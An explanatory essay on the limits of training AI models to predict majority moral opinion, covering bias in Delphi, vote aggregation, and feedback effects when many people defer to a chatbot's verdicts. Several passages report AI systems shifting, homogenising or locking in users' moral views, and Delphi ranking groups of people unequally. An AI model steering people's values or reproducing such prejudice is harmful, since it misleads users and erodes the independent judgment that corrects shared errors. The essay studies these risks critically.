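Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues trained on crowd judgments, shows that a model can also pick up prejudices that the crowd never endorsed. After its release in 2021, users found that it ranked being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay, and being a white man above being a Black woman. Many of the people who supplied the judgments would surely have rejected those rankings if asked directly. The rankings probably came from associations in the training text and from using a method meant for comparing acts to compare descriptions of people. The developers soon released a version that made fewer such errors, which required them to decide which outputs were errors.

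Talat and colleagues object that a system like Delphi is prescriptive, whatever its developers intended. Removing the offensive rankings would not answer this objection, because the system would still turn a description of what some people think into a norm.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, call inferring what is ethical from people's observed values a version of the naturalistic fallacy, which they define as inferring what ought to be solely from what is. Their example is "Few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical." Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed values would make the inference valid, but they reject that premise because whole societies have condoned slavery and racism.

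People who defer to a predicted majority can avoid this fallacy by treating the majority's opinion as fallible evidence, like a thermometer reading. They then need some reason beyond the count of opinions to think that the majority is reliable about this kind of act.

### What dissenters leave in the record

A language model learns from text, which includes the arguments of people who disagreed with the majority. The inheritance argument overlooks this because it reduces public opinion to a single number. In 1737 Benjamin Lay, a Quaker in Pennsylvania, published a book attacking Christians who kept slaves. A model trained on the text of his time could have learned his arguments along with the opinions of the slaveholders.

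A model that merely predicts opinion uses dissenters' arguments only to estimate how many people will accept them. In 1958, such a model could have explained in detail why 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage and still have answered that it was wrong. A model can benefit from the dissenters only if their arguments can change its verdict even when they don't persuade most people.

It also has to tell good dissenters from bad ones. Siding with the minority on interracial marriage would have worked in 1958, when most Americans disapproved of it, but not in 2021, when only a few did. It is a more promising sign if dissenters rely on facts the majority gets wrong, or appeal to a principle the majority already accepts.

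People who talked with Talkie in Yakura's experiment often noticed that the model endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups unequally, and they challenged it on the inconsistency. So text from before 1930 already contained the material for criticising the period's prejudices. But pointing out an inconsistency doesn't settle which of the two views to give up, and a committed racist could resolve this one by rejecting equality.

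Some arguments were never recorded, either because of censorship or because the people who could have made them never learned to write, and no model can recover them. A model may also need moral concepts that don't yet exist. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI systems which assist with moral philosophy might find such concepts, whereas projecting trends from data can only amplify existing ones.

As a rough test, researchers could give a model trained on pre-1930 text the period's best arguments on both sides of a question and check whether its verdicts move towards views that have held up since. The historical model Talkie may be too weak for this. Yakura and colleagues kept its task short partly because it has trouble staying coherent in long conversations.

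### What averaging does to a minority

Noothigattu and colleagues' system for driverless cars averages the weights that different people give to features of an accident, such as the number of victims. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how this averaging affects a minority. Their simplified model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. If we draw each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, the angle φ between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, the groups prefer different outcomes in half of all choices.

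The system's own arrow points in the direction of the average, which lies closer to the majority's. If α is the minority's share of the population and everybody reports honestly, the minority wins a fraction a/φ of the disputes, where a is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow:

tan a = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Choices on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
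|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. A majority vote on each case would be worse for the minority, which would lose every dispute.

Even this limited influence can disappear if people misreport their preferences. Suppose the 70% majority cares only about saving more lives, and the minority only about sparing pedestrians rather than passengers. Their honest weights for these features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.7, 0.3). If the majority instead reports (0.90, -0.43), as if it preferred to spare passengers, the average becomes (0.63, 0). The system then ignores whether people are pedestrians or passengers, as the majority wants, and the minority can't improve its position by changing its report.

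Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could do better by changing its report. With a 30% minority, there is no stable outcome once the groups disagree on about 86% of choices or more.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website had little reason to misreport their preferences because no car was going to act on their answers, but people who expected a car to do so would have a reason. The result also depends on giving every arrow the same length. Without that limit, a minority with very strong preferences can outweigh the majority, as in the earlier example with three voters.

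One alternative that Feffer and colleagues consider is to take the median of each weight. Nobody in their model then has a reason to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another is to choose one person at random and follow their preferences. This gives the minority influence in exact proportion to its size, and again nobody gains by lying. Economists have long objected that this method leaves too much to chance.

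A chatbot's temperature setting also affects how often it gives a minority's view, although the chatbot doesn't average explicit weights. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned a 70–30 split gives the minority's verdict to 30% of users, and at a temperature near zero it gives that verdict to almost none of them.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method for finding the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

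In their best-known example, people answer whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the rule correctly picks it. In tests on topics such as state capitals and skin lesion diagnosis, the rule made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

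Suppose 35% of people call a common practice wrong, but on average people expect only 15% to do so. A majority vote gives the answer "not wrong", but the rule gives "wrong" because that answer is 20 points more common than people expected.

To see why this could be a sign of truth, suppose everyone starts with a probability of 0.2 that the practice is wrong. If it is wrong, 35% of people will notice something troubling about it. If it isn't, 5% will mistakenly think they have. Everyone knows these rates. By Bayes' theorem, people who are troubled raise their probability to 0.64, so they answer "wrong", and they predict that 24% of people will answer "wrong". The others lower their probability to 0.15 and predict that 9% will.

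If the practice is wrong, 35% vote "wrong" and the average prediction is 0.35 × 24% + 0.65 × 9%, or about 15%, so the rule picks "wrong". If it isn't wrong, only 5% vote "wrong" and the average prediction is about 10%, so the rule picks "not wrong". The rule is right both times because each person, unsure which case holds, predicts a figure between 5% and 35%, so the actual vote is above the average prediction when the practice is wrong and below it when it isn't.

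The proof assumes that people answer honestly, reason well about probabilities, start from the same beliefs, and know how opinion would divide if the practice were wrong and if it weren't. Most importantly, it assumes that more people would call the practice wrong if it were wrong than if it weren't. The same kind of assumption is plausible for questions about state capitals, because some people have looked at a map. For a moral question, it requires that some people have noticed a real moral fact and are not simply expressing their upbringing.

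When that assumption fails, the rule can favour prejudice. Suppose 35% of people privately think that one race is inferior to another, but the view is so taboo that others expect only 15% to hold it. The rule then picks the racist answer. It also picks the majority's answer when a small group is right to oppose a practice but campaigns so loudly that people overestimate the group's size.

It is also unclear whether the rule would have helped in 1958. It would have picked "acceptable" only if people had predicted that fewer than 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage. Today, a model without such data could try to estimate both the vote and people's predictions of it, but errors in either estimate could reverse the result.

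### Correcting the judgments themselves

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose predicting what people would judge if they were better informed and less biased. Their main example is deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. Researchers ask people which features of the patients should matter, have them choose between many pairs of patients, and build a model of their choices. They then correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias. If people's choices depend on a patient's race even though they say it shouldn't matter, the researchers can remove race from the model.

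This improves on predicting raw opinion because it holds people to standards they accept themselves. It would remove many of the errors people make when they are tired, misinformed or prejudiced in ways they disavow. But most people in 1958 did not disavow their prejudice against interracial marriage. If asked whether race should matter in choosing whom to marry, many would have said yes. To remove the influence of that prejudice, the researchers would have had to decide that it was a bias, which is what they and the public disagreed about.

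Kim, Donaldson and Hooker noticed a similar problem with the Moral Machine, whose designers left race out of its scenarios. This kept racial bias out of the results, but it was an ethical choice that the designers could not have derived from the data.

Predictions of idealised judgments are also hard to check, because no poll can record what people would think if they knew everything relevant. Researchers could test part of a prediction by giving a random sample of people the missing facts and some time to discuss them, then comparing their new opinions with the model's prediction. The people in the sample might still share a moral error that no available fact would correct.

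Another approach is to predict what people will think later. In 1958, a model that correctly forecast the opinion of 2021 would have given a verdict in favor of interracial marriage. One ProgressGym test rewards models for being close to the values of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues compared models that followed each century's values with models that extrapolated from past changes. Straight-line extrapolation never did best. A more complex form of extrapolation did best in some settings, and following did best in others. They call the results exploratory.

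The Gallup figures show how rough such forecasts can be. Approval rose from 4% in 1958 to 20% in 1968, and a straight line through those points reaches 50% in about 1987, some ten years before Gallup first recorded a majority. In 1958 there was no earlier poll to extrapolate from. A bigger problem is that opinion can also change for the worse. In 1928, a good forecast of later German opinion might have led to worse verdicts than the opinion of the time did.

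### Giving some people more weight

If some people judge better than others, their votes should count for more. When voters err independently and each is right with a known probability p, the best weight for each vote on a yes-or-no question is log(p / (1 − p)). A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six voters like the second to outvote the first.

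Moral judges have no agreed track record from which to calculate p. If researchers measured competence by agreement with the majority, they would give the least weight to the dissenters who might correct the majority's errors. Americans who approved of interracial marriage in 1958 would have scored badly on that question.

Choosing experts by profession doesn't avoid the problem. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker discuss a system that learned from the intuitions of professional ethicists. They argue that the claim that ethicists usually judge correctly is empirical, and that we can't test it without first identifying valid principles by some other means. Once we have those principles, we may as well apply them directly.

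A doctor can test a new thermometer on patients whose temperature is already known and then use it on others. Similarly, researchers could test moral judges on clear cases, such as gratuitous cruelty, and rely on the best judges in harder ones. This would filter out careless or callous people, but it would not reliably catch a shared error, because everyone who makes the error may think the case is clear. In 1958, for example, researchers could have included interracial marriage as a clear case of wrongdoing.

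### Reporting the spread of views

A model could also report how public opinions divide, without trying to correct them, and give the main reasons on each side. For a question like the one about the partner's phone, this would at least show the asker that people disagree.

In the worst cases, though, the spread of opinion gives little warning. In 1958, reporting that 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage would have made the prevailing view seem more certain. A breakdown by group could be more useful. In 1968, reporting that most non-white Americans approved while few white Americans did would have suggested that something other than good judgment was shaping the majority's view. But somebody still has to decide which groups to report separately, and a model could split the same poll by age or region, which would hide the racial divide.

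The minority's reasons can help even when the minority is tiny. If an asker reads that 4% of people object to a practice because it harms those who can't complain, the asker can check whether it does. An asker who sees only the percentage may dismiss the objectors as eccentrics.

### Where the standard of error comes from

A model can't correct a widely shared moral error without some way to detect it, and more data about people's opinions won't provide one. Factual mistakes are the easiest to find. If people disapprove of a marriage because they think the children will be unhealthy, doctors can check whether this is true. If it is false, a model with that information could discount the disapproval without first determining what makes a marriage wrong.

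Williams gives an example in which moral and factual knowledge must be combined. Suppose it is wrong to kill self-aware beings unnecessarily. Society still has to discover that dolphins are self-aware, that certain nets kill them, and how to feed people without those nets. If a philosopher, a scientist and an engineer each knew one part of this, dolphins would keep dying until somebody combined the parts and persuaded the fishermen. A model that has read the work of all three might be good at combining what they know.

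When the facts are not in dispute, we have to test a moral judgment against other moral judgments. We can look for principles that people accept in general but break in particular cases, or ask whether people would accept a practice if it were done to them. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state we reach by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Most moral philosophers work this way, and the method can overturn a popular view. But it starts from judgments that people already hold, and if the most secure of those are mistaken, the result may be consistent and still wrong.

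Kim, Donaldson and Hooker propose three principles that don't rest on observed opinion: generalisation (roughly, acting only on reasons that everyone could act on), maximising utility and respecting autonomy. A model that applied them could disagree with any majority. But philosophers dispute all three, so whoever builds them into a model takes a side, and users would be deferring partly to the builder.

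Since no standard is beyond doubt, Williams recommends making errors easier to find and undo. He would put far more resources into research and moral inquiry, and write laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. As a warning, he cites an amendment to the US Constitution that Congress passed in 1861, which would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, but which the states did not ratify.

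Someone asking whether to look through their partner's phone can apply some of this without a complete moral theory. They can ask the model which facts the majority view relies on, check whether those facts hold in their own relationship, and consider whether they would accept the same reasons if their partner wanted to read their messages.

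## What happens when many people rely on the same predictions

One person who takes a model's verdict about a partner's phone barely affects public opinion. But if most people take their verdicts from the same model, public opinion partly copies the model's output and becomes weaker evidence about right and wrong.

### How copying removes evidence

A crowd's majority can be much more reliable than its individual members only if the members form their opinions partly on their own. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 0.6 probability of being right about an act. The majority is then almost always right. Now suppose 900 of them repeat a model's prediction of the majority view. The other 100 can't outvote them, so the majority view is whatever the model predicted. If the model mispredicts 5% of the time, the majority is wrong 5% of the time instead of almost never.

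It takes far fewer than 900 copiers to do this damage:

| People who copy a wrong prediction | Chance that the majority of all 1,000 is still right |
|---|---|
| 0 | practically 100% |
| 100 | over 99% |
| 150 | 75% |
| 200 | 7% |
| 300 | practically 0% |

Suppose each person in a crowd of 1,000 is right with probability 0.6. If about 167 of them, one sixth of the crowd, copy the same wrong answer, the right answer loses its expected majority, because the remaining 833 give only about 500 right answers. If each person were right with probability 0.8, it would take about 375 copiers.

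A later poll wouldn't reveal the problem. If 900 people copy the model's wrong answer and 40 of the other 100 reach it on their own, the poll will show 94% agreement with the model, even though most people would have disagreed if they had thought for themselves. A researcher who checks the model against that poll will conclude that it predicted opinion well. So the more people have already consulted a model, the weaker a high correlation is as evidence that models can predict what people would think on their own.

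Using several models helps only a little. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The correlation may be different for moral verdicts.

Independent judges often disagree, even when they are very good. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Too little disagreement can therefore be a warning that people are copying. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit" and point out that, before measuring it, one must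 allow for easy questions, on which everyone agrees anyway. That is hard to do for moral questions, which can seem easy just because everyone has the same answer.

### A simple model of the feedback

If developers keep retraining a model on current opinion, its predictions affect the opinions it later learns from. Let x be the average opinion of an act, m the average view people would reach unaided, and d the weight they give to the prediction. If the model predicts current opinion perfectly, its output is x, and after one round of consultation and retraining

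next x = (1 − d)m + d x

Subtracting m from both sides shows that the gap between x and m shrinks to d times its size each round.

Suppose people rate secretly reading a partner's messages at -2 on average, but would rate it at -3 if they thought unaided about new evidence of the harm it does. With d = 0.5, the error halves each round, so average opinion moves to -2.5 and then to -2.75. With d = 0.9, it moves only to -2.1 in the first round, and the error takes about 6.6 rounds to halve, which is more than six years if developers retrain the model once a year. If people rely on the prediction entirely (d = 1), average opinion stays at -2.

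A perfect predictor therefore only delays a correction, but an imperfect one can move opinion permanently away from m. If its output is always b points too high, opinion settles at m + b × d / (1 − d). Exaggeration is more dangerous than a constant error, and many models rate acts more extremely than people do. The table shows what happens if the model's rating is 1.3 times the human average and m is -2, on a scale that ends at -4.

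| Weight on the prediction (d) | Time for an old error to halve | Permanent shift from a constant bias of 0.1 points | Where opinion settles if the model exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | less than one round | 0.025 points | -2.2 |
| 0.5 | one round | 0.1 points | -2.9 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 rounds | 0.9 points | -3.8 |

The formula also assumes that the model reports an average. Chatbots more often give a yes-or-no verdict that matches the majority view, in which case an old error may never be corrected. If 40% of people repeat the old majority's verdict, the new view needs the support of more than 83% of everyone else to become the majority. In 1997, Gallup found that 64% of Americans approved of interracial marriage. If 40% of Americans had been repeating a model's old verdict against it, and the rest had approved at that 64% rate, a poll would have found only 38% approval. A model trained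 on that poll would have kept giving the old verdict. Reporting percentages instead of a verdict would reduce this risk, because people could see the new view gaining support.

The model tracks only the average opinion. Among other things, it leaves out that relying on a shared prediction makes people more alike. If each person gives the prediction a weight of d, the differences between their opinions eventually shrink to (1 − d) times their original size. With d = 0.9, they shrink to a tenth, even if the average ends up exactly where it would have been otherwise. Dissenters would then be much harder to notice.

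It also leaves out conversations between people. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of mathematical models of opinion, describes the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which each person has a fixed private opinion but is also influenced by the opinions their neighbours express. In the formula above, a single predictor replaces all the neighbours. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) extends such models to people who communicate through an AI system with a fixed bias, and finds that the bias grows as they exchange opinions.

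The most serious omission is that m doesn't change with how much people rely on the model. But people who rely on it may stop forming their own views, or the model may change the views they would form. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points out that removing machine-written text from training data doesn't solve this problem, because some of the people who wrote the remaining text got their opinions from a model.

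### How far people defer

How much this matters depends on how much weight people give a model's verdict. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports a December 2022 experiment in which US residents read an answer from ChatGPT arguing for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then answered a trolley problem themselves. When the sacrifice meant pushing a stranger off a bridge, 63% approved after reading advice in favour and 25% after reading advice against. If everyone either copied the advice or ignored it, the 38-percentage-point gap is the share who copied it. Yet 80% of participants thought they would have given the same answer without the advice.

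That estimate is probably too high for ordinary use. The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. People who had paid little attention to the advice were presumably less influenced by it. Few participants would have had a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, which probably also made them easier to influence.

The same researchers then tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were what persuaded people. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 1,269 people faced the bridge dilemma. When the advice included an argument, 70% approved of the sacrifice after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, not significantly different from those with one. Advice attributed to a human moral adviser had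 a similar effect. The researchers suggest that people take any advice that gets them out of a dilemma.

Estimates are lower for more ordinary choices. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used dilemmas such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 after learning that you could get $300 online. In the first study, 189 people in the UK read advice written by GPT-4o but labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a philosopher. On a 100-point scale from the selfish choice to the altruistic one, answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The label made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

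In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot about other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance when members of a group project weren't doing their share. This lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but didn't make its later moral advice less persuasive. Selfish and altruistic advice moved their answers about 24 points apart.

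In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. Advice with no reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, and good reasons added no significant effect. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, moved answers about 7 points the other way. The researchers had not predicted this reversal, so it needs to be replicated. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer if the advice "seems good enough". People who defer on this basis would reject a bizarre verdict but accept a plausible mistake, which could then spread to many people.

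If we treat the advice as recommending one end of the scale or the other, these shifts correspond to weights of roughly 13% and 24%. These are close to the 20% to 30% that people typically give to other people's advice, according to earlier research cited in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026).

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared an AI adviser with a human majority. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas. A control group answered alone. Others answered after hearing the answers of the first four of six actors on a video call, an AI that gave only its answers, or an AI that added a sentence or two of justification. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the AI gave answers that went against common moral norms.

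People conformed to the AI that gave justifications about as much as to the actors, and 0.80 standard deviations more than to the AI that gave none. This conflicts with the other experiments, in which justifications added little. Perhaps justifications matter more when the advice is surprising, since an unexplained answer that seems wrong is easy to dismiss as a malfunction. Each group had only about 40 people, so the estimates are rough.

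Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave justifications and 0.8% for the AI that gave none. Many people who went along with the actors had evidently kept their own opinions, so a secret ballot would still have revealed those opinions. People who adopted the AI's answer usually wrote it down too, which suggests that a secret ballot would not show what they had thought before.

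The influence can last for at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Two weeks later, the group that had talked to the rule-based version still leaned more towards rules, by 0.53 standard deviations, and the other group leaned more towards consequences, by 0.73 standard deviations.

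In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found lasting shifts among 47 people who returned after two weeks, but the study's design makes the size of those shifts hard to judge. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second try anyway. The researchers report that this drift doesn't explain their result, but ratings in their comparison condition started near the middle, where they had less room to drift.

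In both studies, researchers told the chatbot which way to argue, so a model that just predicts opinion might have less influence. The experiments also gave everyone advice, whereas d in the formula is an average over the whole population. If 30% of people consulted a model about an act and gave its verdict a weight of 0.25, d would be about 0.08. Nobody has measured d, but values near 0.9 would require much heavier reliance than these experiments found.

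### Lock-in: what is simulated and what is observed

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback between AI systems and their users could entrench false beliefs. In the paper's mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each round, every person makes a new, imperfect measurement and learns the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice.

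With N − 1 people, let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. Beliefs fail to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, the double-counted evidence grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate only steadily, so people become increasingly confident in a false answer. In the earlier formula, people always give their own view the same weight, so they keep correcting errors.

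With 100 people, both kinds of trust need only exceed about 0.1 to pass the threshold. But if the AI gives each person a weight of 1/100, as in an average, then (N − 1)λ₁ is about 1, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1. People would then have to trust the AI's estimate more than its stated confidence warrants. A predictor that treats 100 opinions as 100 independent pieces of evidence therefore carries a much greater risk of lock-in than one that averages them.

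Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions on a controversial topic. Another copy played an authority that summarised their opinions and reported back to them. On all four topics, the simulated people converged on a view near one end of the spectrum. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation included no new evidence, and the simulated people were language models following instructions about how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but doesn't measure how likely it is.

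The observational part of the study used 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend also turned downwards at each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

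This is weak evidence of lock-in. Users may have changed what they used the chatbot for when a new version arrived, and they could discuss a narrower range of topics without agreeing more about them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

Personalised assistants could cause a different kind of lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which each person has an assistant that learns their values and pulls them back towards what it has learned. If circumstances change, the assistant can hold its user to values that no longer fit. People in the model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a user can keep trusting the assistant even as the values they share become less suited to their circumstances. Giving everyone their own predictor would preserve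 differences between people, but might make it harder for each person to change their values.

Spiro looked for AI influence in real forecasts by comparing forecasts made shortly before and after ChatGPT's launch on 179 questions from a forecasting site. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but movement towards the true outcomes explained this. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The site's forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer.

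### What people relied on before

People's moral opinions were never fully independent of one another. People learn their morals from parents, friends, religious leaders and newspapers, so a shared predictor should be compared with these influences.

Suppose 1,020 people belong to 51 circles of friends, and each circle adopts the view of one member. If those 51 members are each independently right 60% of the time, so are their followers, but the majority of circles is right about 93% of the time. A model that correctly predicts this majority 95% of the time is right about 88% of the time, so a person who follows the model instead of their circle goes from 60% to 88%. But if everyone follows the model, the majority's reliability falls from 93% to 88%. They would do even worse on a new question, because no circle would have formed an opinion for the model to predict.

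A predictor can also introduce people to views they would never hear from their friends. Someone whose friends all check each other's phones may first question the habit on learning that most adults disapprove of it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can expose people to alternatives and help those who have nobody else to ask. They also stress that most studies so far measure whether people consult AI, or are willing to, rather than whether they act on its advice without checking it.

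Mixing people with models may preserve more variety than letting models influence only each other. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed networks of people and AI kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. It also mentions preliminary evidence that opinions are less polarised in mixed networks.

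Developers could weaken the feedback by training models on the answers people give before they see a prediction. In the formula, the prediction would then be m instead of x, and an old error would disappear after one round, whatever d is. But this works only if people still form an opinion before they ask a model, and if earlier conversations with one haven't shaped that opinion. Someone wondering about a partner's phone can help by deciding what they think, and why, before they open the chatbot.
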